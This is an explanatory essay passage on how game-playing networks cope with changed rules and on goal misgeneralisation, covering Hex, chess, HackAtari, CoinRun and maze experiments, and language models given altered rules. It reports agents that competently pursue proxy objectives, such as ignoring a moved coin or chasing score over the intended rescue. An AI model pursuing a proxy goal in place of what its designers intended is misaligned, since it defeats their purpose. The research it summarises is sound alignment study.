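The rule changes discussed so far leave most of Go intact. A network that misjudges a point of komi or a few dead stones can still open well and win fights. Changes to the board, the legal moves or the goal are larger and affect the whole game. Unlike KataGo's network, most of the networks researchers have tested on such changes receive no information about the rules, so the program can adjust only through search or further training.

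### Fitting a network to another game

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran the widest tests on board games in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on games from Ludii, a library of more than 500 games in a common format, then used a network trained on one game to play another.

A network of this kind takes the board as input in the form of a stack of grids. Each grid records one kind of fact about every point, such as whether Black has a stone there or whether the last move was played there. The output is a second stack, with numbers for the possible moves. Two games can have different stacks, so the team had to decide which grids in one game correspond to which grids in the other.

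Some grids, such as the one for whose turn it is, mean the same thing in every game. For pieces, the team's software matches each one to the piece with the same name in the old game or, if there is none, to the piece with the most similar rules. It then copies the weights attached to each matched grid. In tests without further training, a new grid with no match has no effect on the network. The layers between the input and output carry over unchanged.

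Moves are harder to match between games. In Hex and Go, players only place stones, so one grid covers every placement. In chess, pieces move from one square to another, and Ludii uses 49 grids for the different distances and directions. A network transferred from a placing game to a moving game gets 49 copies of its one grid. A network transferred the other way loses nearly everything it had learned about which moves to propose.

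The matching doesn't depend on the game's goal, so a black stone in Hex counts as the same thing as a black stone in Go.

Each network trained for 20 hours on the same hardware. In the zero-shot tests, the transferred network played 300 games of the new game against a network that had trained on it. Both programs ran 800 search passes per move under the new game's rules. A transferred network as good as its opponent would score 50%. A draw apparently counted as half a win, since some of the percentages don't match a whole number of wins in 300 games.

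### Changing the board

The team tested nine games in two to six variants each, and most variants differed only in board size. The network can run on a board of any size because it applies the same small filters at every point and then pools the results to estimate who will win.

Hex is a clear example of the effect. Each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones, and exactly one player succeeds. In Misère Hex, the player who connects their sides loses.

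| Network trained on | Wins at 11×11 Hex | Wins at 19×19 Hex | Wins at 11×11 Misère Hex | Wins at Misère Hex after 20 more hours of training on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7×7 Hex | 14.7% | 91.7% | 0% | 56.7% |
| 9×9 Hex | 56.3% | 100% | 0% | 93.7% |
| 11×11 Hex | – | 100% | 0% | 98.3% |
| 13×13 Hex | 0% | 100% | 0% | 57.3% |
| 19×19 Hex | 0% | – | 0% | 3.3% |
| 11×11 Misère Hex | 0% | 0% | – | – |

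The 100% scores are partly due to weak opponents. Games on large boards take longer, so 20 hours gave the 19×19 network much less practice, and it lost every game on every smaller board. Still, the networks trained on small boards must have learned something that works on a large one, or they couldn't have beaten even a weak specialist so consistently.

Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, gives a more even comparison. Most of the skill carried over between board sizes, with the network trained on a 13×13 board scoring 51% on a 15×15 board and the network trained on a 15×15 board scoring 41% on a 13×13 board.

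Changing the shape of the board hurt performance more. In Breakthrough, a race between two sets of pawn-like pieces, no network trained on a square board scored above 3% on a hexagonal one, or the reverse. The shape determines which cells are neighbours, and therefore which moves are legal. After 20 hours of training on the new board, all the transferred networks were at least nearly as strong as the specialists, and some were much stronger.

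### Reversing the goal

Every Hex network lost all 300 games of Misère Hex, and the Misère network lost every game of Hex. The better Hex networks more likely scored 0% because they were still playing Hex than because they were playing nonsense.

A Hex network has no input that distinguishes Hex from Misère Hex, so it proposes the same moves in both. Those proposals were good enough to win every game of 19×19 Hex. Only search could account for the Misère Hex goal, and only in lines that reached the end of the game. By then the player may have built a chain that is hard to avoid completing.

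The scores alone don't prove that the Hex network was playing competently toward its old goal. Whoever loses a game of Misère Hex has connected two sides, so the network achieved that goal in all 300 games. But its opponent was trying to make it connect, and might have made a random player connect too. Soemers and colleagues report only the win rates. A better test would compare how quickly the Hex network and a random player connect against the same opponent. If the Hex network connected much sooner, it would be playing competently, but toward the wrong goal.

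Reversing the sign of the value estimate wouldn't fix the problem. The estimate is based on both players trying to connect, but in Misère Hex both try not to, so a position that is hopeless for White in Hex isn't necessarily good for White in Misère Hex.

The team then trained each transferred network on its new game for another 20 hours and matched it against the network that had trained only on that game. The 11×11 Hex network now won 98.3% of its games of Misère Hex. It had trained for twice as long as its opponent, but half of that time was spent on Hex, which has the opposite goal. The two networks would have been about equal if the Hex training had been worthless, so what the network had learned about making connections evidently helped it avoid them.

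The 19×19 network, which had little practice at Hex, scored 3.3%, so it was a worse starting point than random weights. Transfer in the other direction was also mixed. After further training, the Misère network scored 45% at 11×11 Hex, 100% at 13×13 and 22% at 19×19.

The old goal might be stored mainly in the layers just before the outputs, where a little training could replace it. The team tried resetting the last layers before the extra training. At Misère Hex, this raised the 7×7 network's score from 57% to 87%, but it lowered the 11×11 network's from 98% to 93%, and the 19×19 network still did badly. Across all the games, they saw few major changes. These results give no reason to think the goal is confined to the last layers.

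### Moving to a different game

Without further training, transfer between distinct games mostly failed. The team tested six games in which players try to form a line of pieces, and 27 of the 30 possible transfers scored below 5%. The three exceptions were all transfers to Connect6, which is played on a 19×19 board and requires six in a row. A network trained on Gomoku scored 36.7%, and two networks trained on a game that counts only diagonal lines scored 31% and 32%.

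Skill at Gomoku probably transfers to Connect6 because a program that builds five in a row will often be close to six. The reverse transfer, from Connect6 to Gomoku, scored 2.3%. This may be because a line of six doesn't win in this version of Gomoku, but the Connect6 network had also had less practice because its board is larger.

In the most impressive result, a network trained on Minishogi, a 5×5 version of Japanese chess, won 97% of its games of full-sized shogi against the specialist. But the specialist had probably learned very little shogi in its 20 hours of training, since a network trained on Hasami Shogi scored 53% against it. Hasami Shogi has only one type of piece and doesn't let players return captured pieces to the board, so it teaches little of what a shogi player needs.

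Further training helped most of the line games. After 20 hours of training on Connect6, networks first trained on Gomoku, Squava or Pentalath beat the specialist in 92% to 95% of games. None of the 30 transfers between line games ended with a win rate below 43%.

Many networks moved from Diagonal Hex to Hex, however, were still much weaker than the specialists after further training. In Diagonal Hex, only cells that touch diagonally are connected, while in Hex, cells are connected if they share an edge. The team suggests that these definitions of connection may be too different, or that the value network may perform poorly because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

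Some of these numbers are unreliable. The team repeated the runs with an adjustment for network size. Hex and Diagonal Hex already use networks of the same size, so the adjustment should have changed nothing, yet the score for moving from 7×7 Diagonal Hex to 11×11 Hex rose from 15% to 56%. Results from a single training run can evidently vary a lot. The score for moving from Gomoku to Connect6 varied less, with 95% in one set of runs and 93% in the other.

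### AlphaZero on altered chess

DeepMind and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied nine changes to the rules of chess in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020). They trained a new network from scratch for each change. Their comparisons use each network only under its own rules, so they don't measure how well a network trained on classical chess would play a variant. The comparisons do show how much the results of training differ between sets of rules, which is a rough guide to how much such a network would have to relearn.

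One measure compares openings. If p is the probability that one network's move proposals give to a sequence of opening moves, and q is the probability given by another network, the difference between them is

difference = average of (log p − log q)

over sequences drawn from the first network. Zero means that the two networks propose the same openings. The authors also estimated what each piece is worth, in pawns, by fitting a simple formula that predicts the winner from the number of pieces each side has.

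| Rules | Type of change | Difference from classical openings | Knight | Queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical chess | – | – | 3.05 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate is a win | Scoring | 2.5 | 2.95 | 8.96 |
| Players may capture their own pieces | Adds moves | 5.2 | 3.10 | 9.42 |
| No castling | Removes moves | 13.2 | 2.97 | 9.49 |
| Pawns move only one square | Removes moves | 20.3 | 2.95 | 9.62 |
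| Pawns may also move sideways | Adds moves | 24.2 | 1.80 | 5.92 |

For the stalemate rule and the rules that remove moves, the difference measures how poorly the classical network predicts the variant's openings. For rules that add moves, that calculation gives infinity, because the classical network gives newly legal moves no probability. For those variants, the table therefore shows how poorly the variant's network predicts classical openings, so the figures for the two groups aren't strictly comparable.

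The number of moves a new rule adds matters less than how useful those moves are. Self-capture adds many legal moves but changes the openings little, since only 0.7% of moves in AlphaZero's games were self-captures. Sideways pawn moves made up 11.4%, and allowing them also changes what the pieces are worth. Giving up a knight for two pawns is normally a bad trade in classical chess but about even when pawns can move sideways. A value network trained on classical chess would misjudge such trades throughout the game.

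Banning castling changes the openings a lot but leaves the values of the pieces almost the same. A network trained on classical chess would probably need to relearn how to get its king to safety more than how to count material.

Changing the stalemate rule in chess is the closest equivalent to changing the scoring in Go. Stalemate occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, and it is normally a draw. Making it a win for the player who forces it does not change which moves are legal. Kramnik found that this had little effect on the opening and middlegame and mainly changed certain endgames. The retrained network ended 37.2% of its decisive games with stalemate, though often when it could have given checkmate instead.

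A network trained on classical chess has learned that stalemating a beaten opponent turns a win into a draw. Under the new rule, which counts stalemate as a win, it might still avoid stalemate and settle for a draw. Endgames that can be won only by stalemate would be a good test of this, but Tomašev and colleagues don't report testing the classical network on them.

### Easier versions of Atari games

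If a change makes a game harder, a lower score is weak evidence that a player failed to adapt, because even a player who has adapted perfectly may do worse. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) mostly tested changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The agents had learned to play ordinary Atari video games from the screen, with rewards based on the score. Each trained on 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

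Their tool, HackAtari, alters a game by overwriting values in the console's memory as it runs. *HackAtari* (2024) describes the first version, which offered 50 variations on 16 games. By 2025 the tool offered more than 224 variations on over 33 games. The scores below are for agents trained by three standard methods, with no training on the altered games.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
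| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

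The team compared the agents with about 130 people on 15 games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Even IMPALA, the agent that coped best, lost more than half its score on 10 of them.

This comparison exaggerates the typical gap. The team chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them. The human players could also learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. Across the wider set of about 30 variations, every type of agent lost a good deal of its score, but IMPALA's average stayed above expert human level.

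The Boxing result serves as a control, because making a boxer red changes neither the rules nor the goal. The agents scored far worse because they no longer recognised what was on the screen. Changes of colour barely affected agents that received a list or map of objects instead of raw pixels, but most of these agents still did badly when the behaviour of the game changed.

The failure in Pong is also a loss of skill. In the ordinary game the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's position to work out where the ball is. When the opponent stops moving, its paddle no longer shows where the ball is, and an agent that relies on it misses. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to do anything other than return the ball. *HackAtari* treats reliance on such shortcuts as goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that loses at Pong isn't competently pursuing another goal.

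In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. An agent trained with a variant of DQN scored 34 in the ordinary game but 0.4 with all the cars stopped. It scored 40 in another version, apparently with the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, so it could evidently still cross an open road. In the version where it scored 0.4, it may have been waiting for the stopped cars to move. If so, it had the right goal, but its skill at crossing depended on moving traffic.

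Kangaroo is the most plausible case of agents pursuing an old objective after the rules change. The player controls a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her child, and the score was the training reward. Blüml and colleagues note that agents put killing enemies ahead of the rescue and call this a conflict with human goals. The agents may have pursued the training objective well while neglecting what people see as the point of the game. With the monkeys gone, an agent could score zero by standing still and punching at nothing or by wandering about. Someone would have to watch it play to find out which.

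Two papers from October 2026 continue this work. *JAXtari* rebuilds Atari-style games from scratch, so researchers can edit them directly instead of altering a console's memory. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* uses HackAtari to test agents trained on 13 games.

### Telling lost skill from an old objective

As in Go, the search procedure and the scoring code carry over completely. In the trained network, local patterns and knowledge of what is connected to what seem to transfer best. Move proposals need retraining when many good moves become illegal or new ones appear, and value estimates need retraining when the result of a position changes. The table applies this to the main types of rule change. Parts of it are inferred, because few experiments changed only one thing.

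| Change | What mostly carries over | What needs new training | Likeliest reason for a low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board size | Local patterns | Judgement of the whole board | Lost skill |
| Legal moves | Whatever doesn't depend on the changed moves | Move proposals, and sometimes the value of pieces | Lost skill |
| Scoring of a few endings | Nearly everything | Estimates for positions that lead to those endings | Old objective, if the mistakes occur mainly there |
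| Reversed winning condition | Knowledge of connections and threats | Both move proposals and value estimates | Old objective, if the network was strong before |

Scoring the same games under both rules is one way to check the last column. If a program does badly under the new rule but well under the old one, it has probably kept both its skill and its old objective, whereas a program that does badly under both has probably lost its skill. The check needs a suitable opponent, because one playing by the new rule can give the program an easy win under the old rule, as in Misère Hex.

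The speed of retraining could also help show whether a network needs only a new objective or has to learn the game again, because a network that needs only a new objective should recover faster. Soemers and colleagues measured the result only after 20 hours, when a quick recovery and a slow one could look the same. Hourly tests would have shown the difference.

Programs for general game playing avoid the problem because they aren't trained on any particular game. In a yearly competition that began in 2005, they receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language, with 5 or 10 minutes to analyse it and one minute per move, IEEE Spectrum reports. From 2007, the leading programs relied on random rollouts. They have no value network trained on another game, so no old objective carries over. They are weaker as a result, and IEEE Spectrum didn't expect them to compete with specialised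 programs at Go.

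## Why training can leave the goal undetermined

The Hex networks that lost every game of Misère Hex had trained only on Hex, which has the opposite goal, so their failure is easy to understand. It is harder to explain why a system would competently pursue an unintended objective when nobody has changed the goal. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, is possible whenever another objective would have earned the same reward in training.

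*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want. The mistake in KataGo's early code for Japanese rules was a misspecification, because it awarded some games to the wrong player. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is right in every training game, and a system can have both problems.

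### Two objectives that fit the same training

If two objectives call for the same behaviour in every training situation, agents that follow them receive the same reward, so reward cannot favour one objective over the other. Which one an agent learns then depends on factors such as the design of its network, the training method and the random starting weights. Researchers call the resulting tendencies inductive biases.

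*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this argument formally. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows, but its definitions apply to any agent. They start with an environment, the versions of it available for training, and a training objective U. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score.

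The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between objectives U and V if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every version of the environment used in training. V diverges substantially from U if, in some possible version, every policy that is optimal for V scores very badly on U.

An agent shows goal misgeneralisation in a new set of versions if it acts optimally by U in all the training versions, but in the new versions acts optimally by some other objective and does very badly by U. Requiring it to act optimally by another objective rules out an agent that has lost its skill.

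In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. If all the training labels are right, an agent that reports whether the code is correct earns the same reward as one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. More training on code the engineer can judge wouldn't separate them.

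Friedl and colleagues derive a general result from these definitions. If a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in the training versions, and the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, then the method may produce an agent that misgeneralises. This is because an agent that follows V throughout is also optimal in training, so the method may produce it.

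The result assumes that the training method does not favour any such agent over another, but real methods do. If their biases favour the intended objective, the ambiguity does no harm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about its own account, which shows that either objective could result but does not predict which one will.

### How little a rare case costs

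Training often includes a few distinguishing cases, so the ambiguity isn't complete. Suppose they make up a share e of the training games. A program's average win rate is then

average win rate = (1 − e) × (win rate in ordinary games) + e × (win rate in distinguishing games)

If one program follows the right rule and another follows the wrong rule but plays equally well in ordinary games, the first term is the same for both. The second term differs by e times the gap between their win rates in the distinguishing games. That gap is at most 1, so following the wrong rule lowers the average win rate by at most e.

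The table applies this to a training run of 4.9 million games, the length of AlphaGo Zero's.

| Share of distinguishing games | Largest loss in average win rate | Number of distinguishing games | Test games needed to notice the largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 percentage points | 245,000 | About 400 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 percentage points | 4,900 | About 1 million |
| 0 | None | None | No number is enough |

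The last column assumes that the program would otherwise win half its test games and that the tests contain the same share of distinguishing games as training. The random error in a win rate measured over n games is then about 0.5/√n, and the column lists the number of games at which the loss is twice that error. KataGo's 200-game test of each new network could easily miss even the 5-point loss.

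This calculation shows a limit on what we can learn from the average win rate, but the program might still learn the right rule. Training adjusts the network after individual games, so 4,900 games might be enough to teach it the rule, or they might have little effect among millions of others. Only experiments can show how many are enough.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a more general version of the bound in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They use scores from 0 to 1 and assume that training may stop at any policy whose average score is within a small margin of the best. If the share of distinguishing cases is no larger than that margin, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy objective everywhere.

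The same policy can do very badly after training. Suppose 0.1% of training situations are distinguishing cases, but 90% of later situations are, and the policy loses more than 0.5 in each by pursuing the proxy. Its average loss is at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.45 afterwards. The team cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete objectives to argue that the loss in each case is often large.

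### The coin and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say their experiments were the first to demonstrate the problem. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained agents on many computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still got through the levels, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

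The reward was correct throughout. The training levels varied in many ways, which taught the agents to deal with obstacles. But collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level went together in every one, so the variety did not separate the two objectives.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and found that the trained agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than the invisible one. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later run in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its advantage of 3.63 percentage points could have come just from avoiding monsters and lava.

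When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, so that it wasn't always at the end of the level, agents went for it much more reliably. Doing this in more levels helped further.

In the team's second experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the team moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions inside a region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the team, because going to the corner no longer always earned the reward in training.

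In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training could not have settled whether the goal was to reach yellow things or to reach lines, and observers can't call the choice a mistake without knowing which the designers meant.

### Checking that the ability survived

An agent that misses a moved coin might have lost its skill. To check this, Langosco and colleagues separately counted how often the agents died or got stuck on levels like those in training, where the coin was usually at the end. The count shows that the agents could get through a level, but not that they could reach a coin on a platform away from their usual route.

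Shah and colleagues set a stricter condition. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which they define as being able to learn it with a little tuning, faster than it could be learned from scratch. The agents that saw 2% of coins in random places can't be used to test this, because they trained with those coins from the start. A better test would be to take an agent that had only seen coins at the end, train it briefly on moved coins, and compare its progress with a new agent's.

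The agent's ability is easier to see in an example from Shah and colleagues, where the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner often showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

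The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past the obstacles and kept losing reward, scoring far lower than a policy that moved at random. In a separate test, they turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. A stuck agent usually scores about zero, so the agent did worse by skilfully following the partner than by losing its skill and getting stuck.

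The agent also received its recent rewards as an input, so it had enough information to notice that the partner was wrong. But the training partner had always been right, so the agent had never needed to check its rewards before following that partner.

### How rare the distinguishing cases can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how common distinguishing cases have to be in three kinds of maze. In one, the cheese is normally in the top left corner, and in another it is normally on a dish. In the third, based on an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only chests bring reward. The ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so the mouse can use every key it finds. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

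The team varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others only on them. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Some of these were impossible to solve, so the team used the scores of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the benchmark for a good score.

The standard training method draws levels at random, so the agent sees levels that distinguish between possible goals only as often as the designers include them. An alternative is to choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is somewhere else. Training on high-regret levels therefore gives the mouse more levels where the cheese is not in the corner, without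 anyone having to know that it has learned to go there.

In theory this solves the problem. The minimax-regret objective is to minimize the agent's regret on the levels where it is largest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within a small margin of that objective also comes within the same margin of the best possible score on any mix of levels. The proof assumes the method can find the levels with the highest regret, which is difficult in practice.

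The experiments used two methods of choosing levels. Replay samples levels at random, stores those with high regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small changes to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Each method either calculated regret exactly, which requires solving the maze, or estimated it from the agent's best score so far on that level.

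| Training method | How common distinguishing levels had to be |
| --- | --- |
| Random sampling | About 10% with the corner and with the keys, about 1% with the dish |
| Replay, estimated regret | 1% was enough with the corner, but this was the least robust regret-based method overall |
| ACCEL, estimated regret | 1% was enough with the corner, but it did worse than random sampling with the keys |
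| ACCEL, exact regret | 0.001% was enough in all three mazes |

No regret-based method solved the problem when the sampled levels included no distinguishing cases and the changes couldn't create any. In a further experiment, ACCEL succeeded without distinguishing cases in the sampled levels, using changes that could move the cheese away from the corner.

Estimated regret worked badly in the key maze because the agent rarely scored highly on levels with few chests. The best score so far was therefore low, so the estimate understated the agent's regret on the levels it most needed to practise.

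When 1% of the levels in the corner maze were distinguishing, the calculation for a share e shows that going to the corner could lower the average score by at most one point out of a hundred, and random sampling didn't correct the behavior. Yet 2% was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun, and 1% was enough in the dish maze. The required share depends on the task, so designers can't rely on a general threshold.

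The method also needs a correct reward in the distinguishing cases, so like self-play it would have missed KataGo's mistake about double ko death.

### What decides when reward doesn't

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in what agents learn when several goals would earn the same reward. Their agents trained in small mazes that each contained one object, such as a red cross. An agent in that maze would earn the same reward whether its goal was to reach red things, crosses or any object. Twelve agents trained on a single kind of object. Another 96 trained on one kind and then a second, with 3 million steps on each.

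The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The 276 pairs came from 24 kinds of object, including some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest effect of any shape. Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal lacked those features. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to favour it more strongly and learned less about the new feature that came with it.

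Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises those values until their total reaches a fixed level. The example below simplifies the model by assuming that every feature's value starts at zero, that the agent learns all features equally fast, and that training stops when the total reaches 2.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
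| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At the start of the second stage, the agent already gives the black cross a value of 1 because it has learned to value crosses. It has only one more point to learn, which it splits between black and cross. The value of red stays the same because no red object appears in this stage. If the agent later finds a red cross and a black cross in one maze, under the model it has a 62% chance of going for the red one, even though its most recent training rewarded only the black one.

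In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 shared parameters to the choices of 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. The model predicted choices better than a version that used only the last stage of training. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less than which goals the training included.

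The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines usually preferred the matching colour, so we can't conclude that agents generally learn shapes before colours. The two experiments used different networks and drew the objects differently, and either could explain why the results differed. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single type of network. They show that the biases of one kind of learner can be predictable, but researchers would have to measure them again for another kind.

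### Whether "goal" adds anything to the description

Shah and colleagues define goals through behaviour. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that goal. This partly answers the objection that the CoinRun agent has a habit of running to the right, and that calling this habit a goal explains nothing. But under this definition, several goals can fit the same behaviour. An agent that reaches the end of a CoinRun level, for example, also reaches a tall wall.

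Langosco and colleagues separated those two possibilities by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. It also had a part called the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training but doesn't choose moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. So the part that chose moves favoured going right, while the critic favoured reaching the wall. As with AlphaGo after a change of rules, no single objective describes every part of the system.

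Even so, a goal can be useful if it predicts behaviour better than a description without one. Langosco and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They compared two explanations of a path through a small maze. On the first, the path comes from an agent heading for some square. On the second, it comes from a "device", meaning a fixed policy that isn't aimed at anything. The probability of a path under the first explanation is

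probability of the path = sum over goals of (prior probability of the goal × probability of the path given that goal)

and the calculation for devices is the same, with policies in place of goals. In the table, a smaller number means that the explanation fits the path better.

| Behaviour | Agent: −log(probability) | Device: −log(probability) | Probability that it is an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
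| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Gets stuck after the starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 6.74% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The second row shows goal misgeneralisation. The path leads to the wrong square, but it is still about 8 million times more probable if it comes from an agent heading for some square than if it comes from the device. The third row shows a loss of skill, and there the device is the better explanation.

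The team generated these paths to test their definition, so the table doesn't show what the CoinRun agents were doing. The calculation also requires choosing prior probabilities for all the goals and devices, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Maze experiments by Brown and Young give more practical support to the idea of a goal. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the pairs they had not used to fit the scores, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents' choices could have been inconsistent, because training had never required them to choose between two possible goals.

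The sceptic can still say that the scores measure how strongly a picture attracts the agent. All the evidence is compatible with that view, and it makes no difference to predicting what the agent will do. It would matter for a claim that the agent plans or stores a description of its goal, but these experiments don't support either claim.

### Where Go fits the argument

Deep Zen Go, a program trained on Chinese rules that played in a tournament under Japanese rules, doesn't meet Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, although it looks like an example. Under their definition, an agent that misgeneralises does badly by its own training objective. To the extent that the rule mismatch affected its play, Zen was still playing to win under Chinese rules, but its developers now wanted it to win under Japanese ones.

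Zen's training didn't leave the choice between the two scoring rules undetermined either. Any training game that would have had different winners under the two rule sets was labeled by the Chinese count. More such games would have made Zen better at Chinese rules but not at Japanese ones. In CoinRun, by contrast, more levels with moved coins corrected the problem, because the reward in those levels matched what the designers wanted.

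Zen also lacked information that the other agents had. The mouse could see the cheese, and the agent among the spheres received its recent rewards. Zen's value network had no input indicating which rules were in force, so no amount of training could have made its evaluations correct under both sets. The definitions that Friedl and colleagues use assume that an agent can choose a different policy for each version of its environment, which a network can't do without some sign of the change.

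KataGo's early passes are more relevant to the argument, because its network had trained on the scoring rule in force and received that rule as an input. The positions in which it passed seem to have been rare in training. If so, a tendency to pass there would have barely affected its training results. The network could have been following another objective or misjudging an unusual position.

Self-play is a poor way to find such positions because both sides use the same network. If the network rates the stray stones as harmless, neither side has an incentive to steer toward a board where they matter. The adversary that Wang and Gleave's team trained was rewarded for beating KataGo, which gave it that incentive. Like the regret-based methods, it produced the rare cases in which its opponent's losses were largest. KataGo's developers could use such an opponent to supply the training games that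 self-play leaves out.

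## Language models that are told the rules in words

KataGo's network can respond to a rule change only if one of its inputs can express it, as with a new komi. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, takes text as its input, so a user can describe any rule in the prompt, even a new one. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* proposes a test in which an AI system would receive a game's rules in plain English only when the game begins, and would fail if it broke any of them. One game it mentions is reverse tic-tac-toe, in which three in a row loses, much as connecting the sides loses in Misère Hex.

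A model that has read a new rule can still fail, either because it cannot apply its skill under that rule or because it has the skill but does what its training rewarded instead of the task in the prompt.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a convention in each of 11 kinds of task. They described the change in the prompt and tried to choose changes that left the task about as hard as before. In the chess task, the model had to judge whether a four-move opening was legal, either from the usual starting position or with the knights and bishops swapped. In SET, a card game, three cards form a set if each attribute (colour, shape, shading and number) is the same on all three or different on all three. The altered version required exactly two of the three cards to have the same number and kept the usual rule for the other attributes.

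The team also asked a simple question about each new rule, such as where the knights and bishops now start, to check whether the model had understood it. These results are for GPT-4 when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Simple question about the altered rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging chess openings | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set of cards | 100% | 61% | 96% |
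| Adding two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90% |

Half of the 400 chess openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50%, and GPT-4's 53.6% could have come from guessing. GPT-4 could give the positions of the swapped pieces, but it couldn't use them to determine which moves were legal.

This looks like lost skill, though accuracy alone can't rule out that the model sometimes followed the old rule. For example, if one SET card shows one symbol and another shows two, the third card needs three symbols under the usual rule, and one or two under the altered rule. A wrong answer with three symbols would suggest the model followed the old rule, while a wrong colour would be an ordinary mistake, but both lower accuracy by the same amount.

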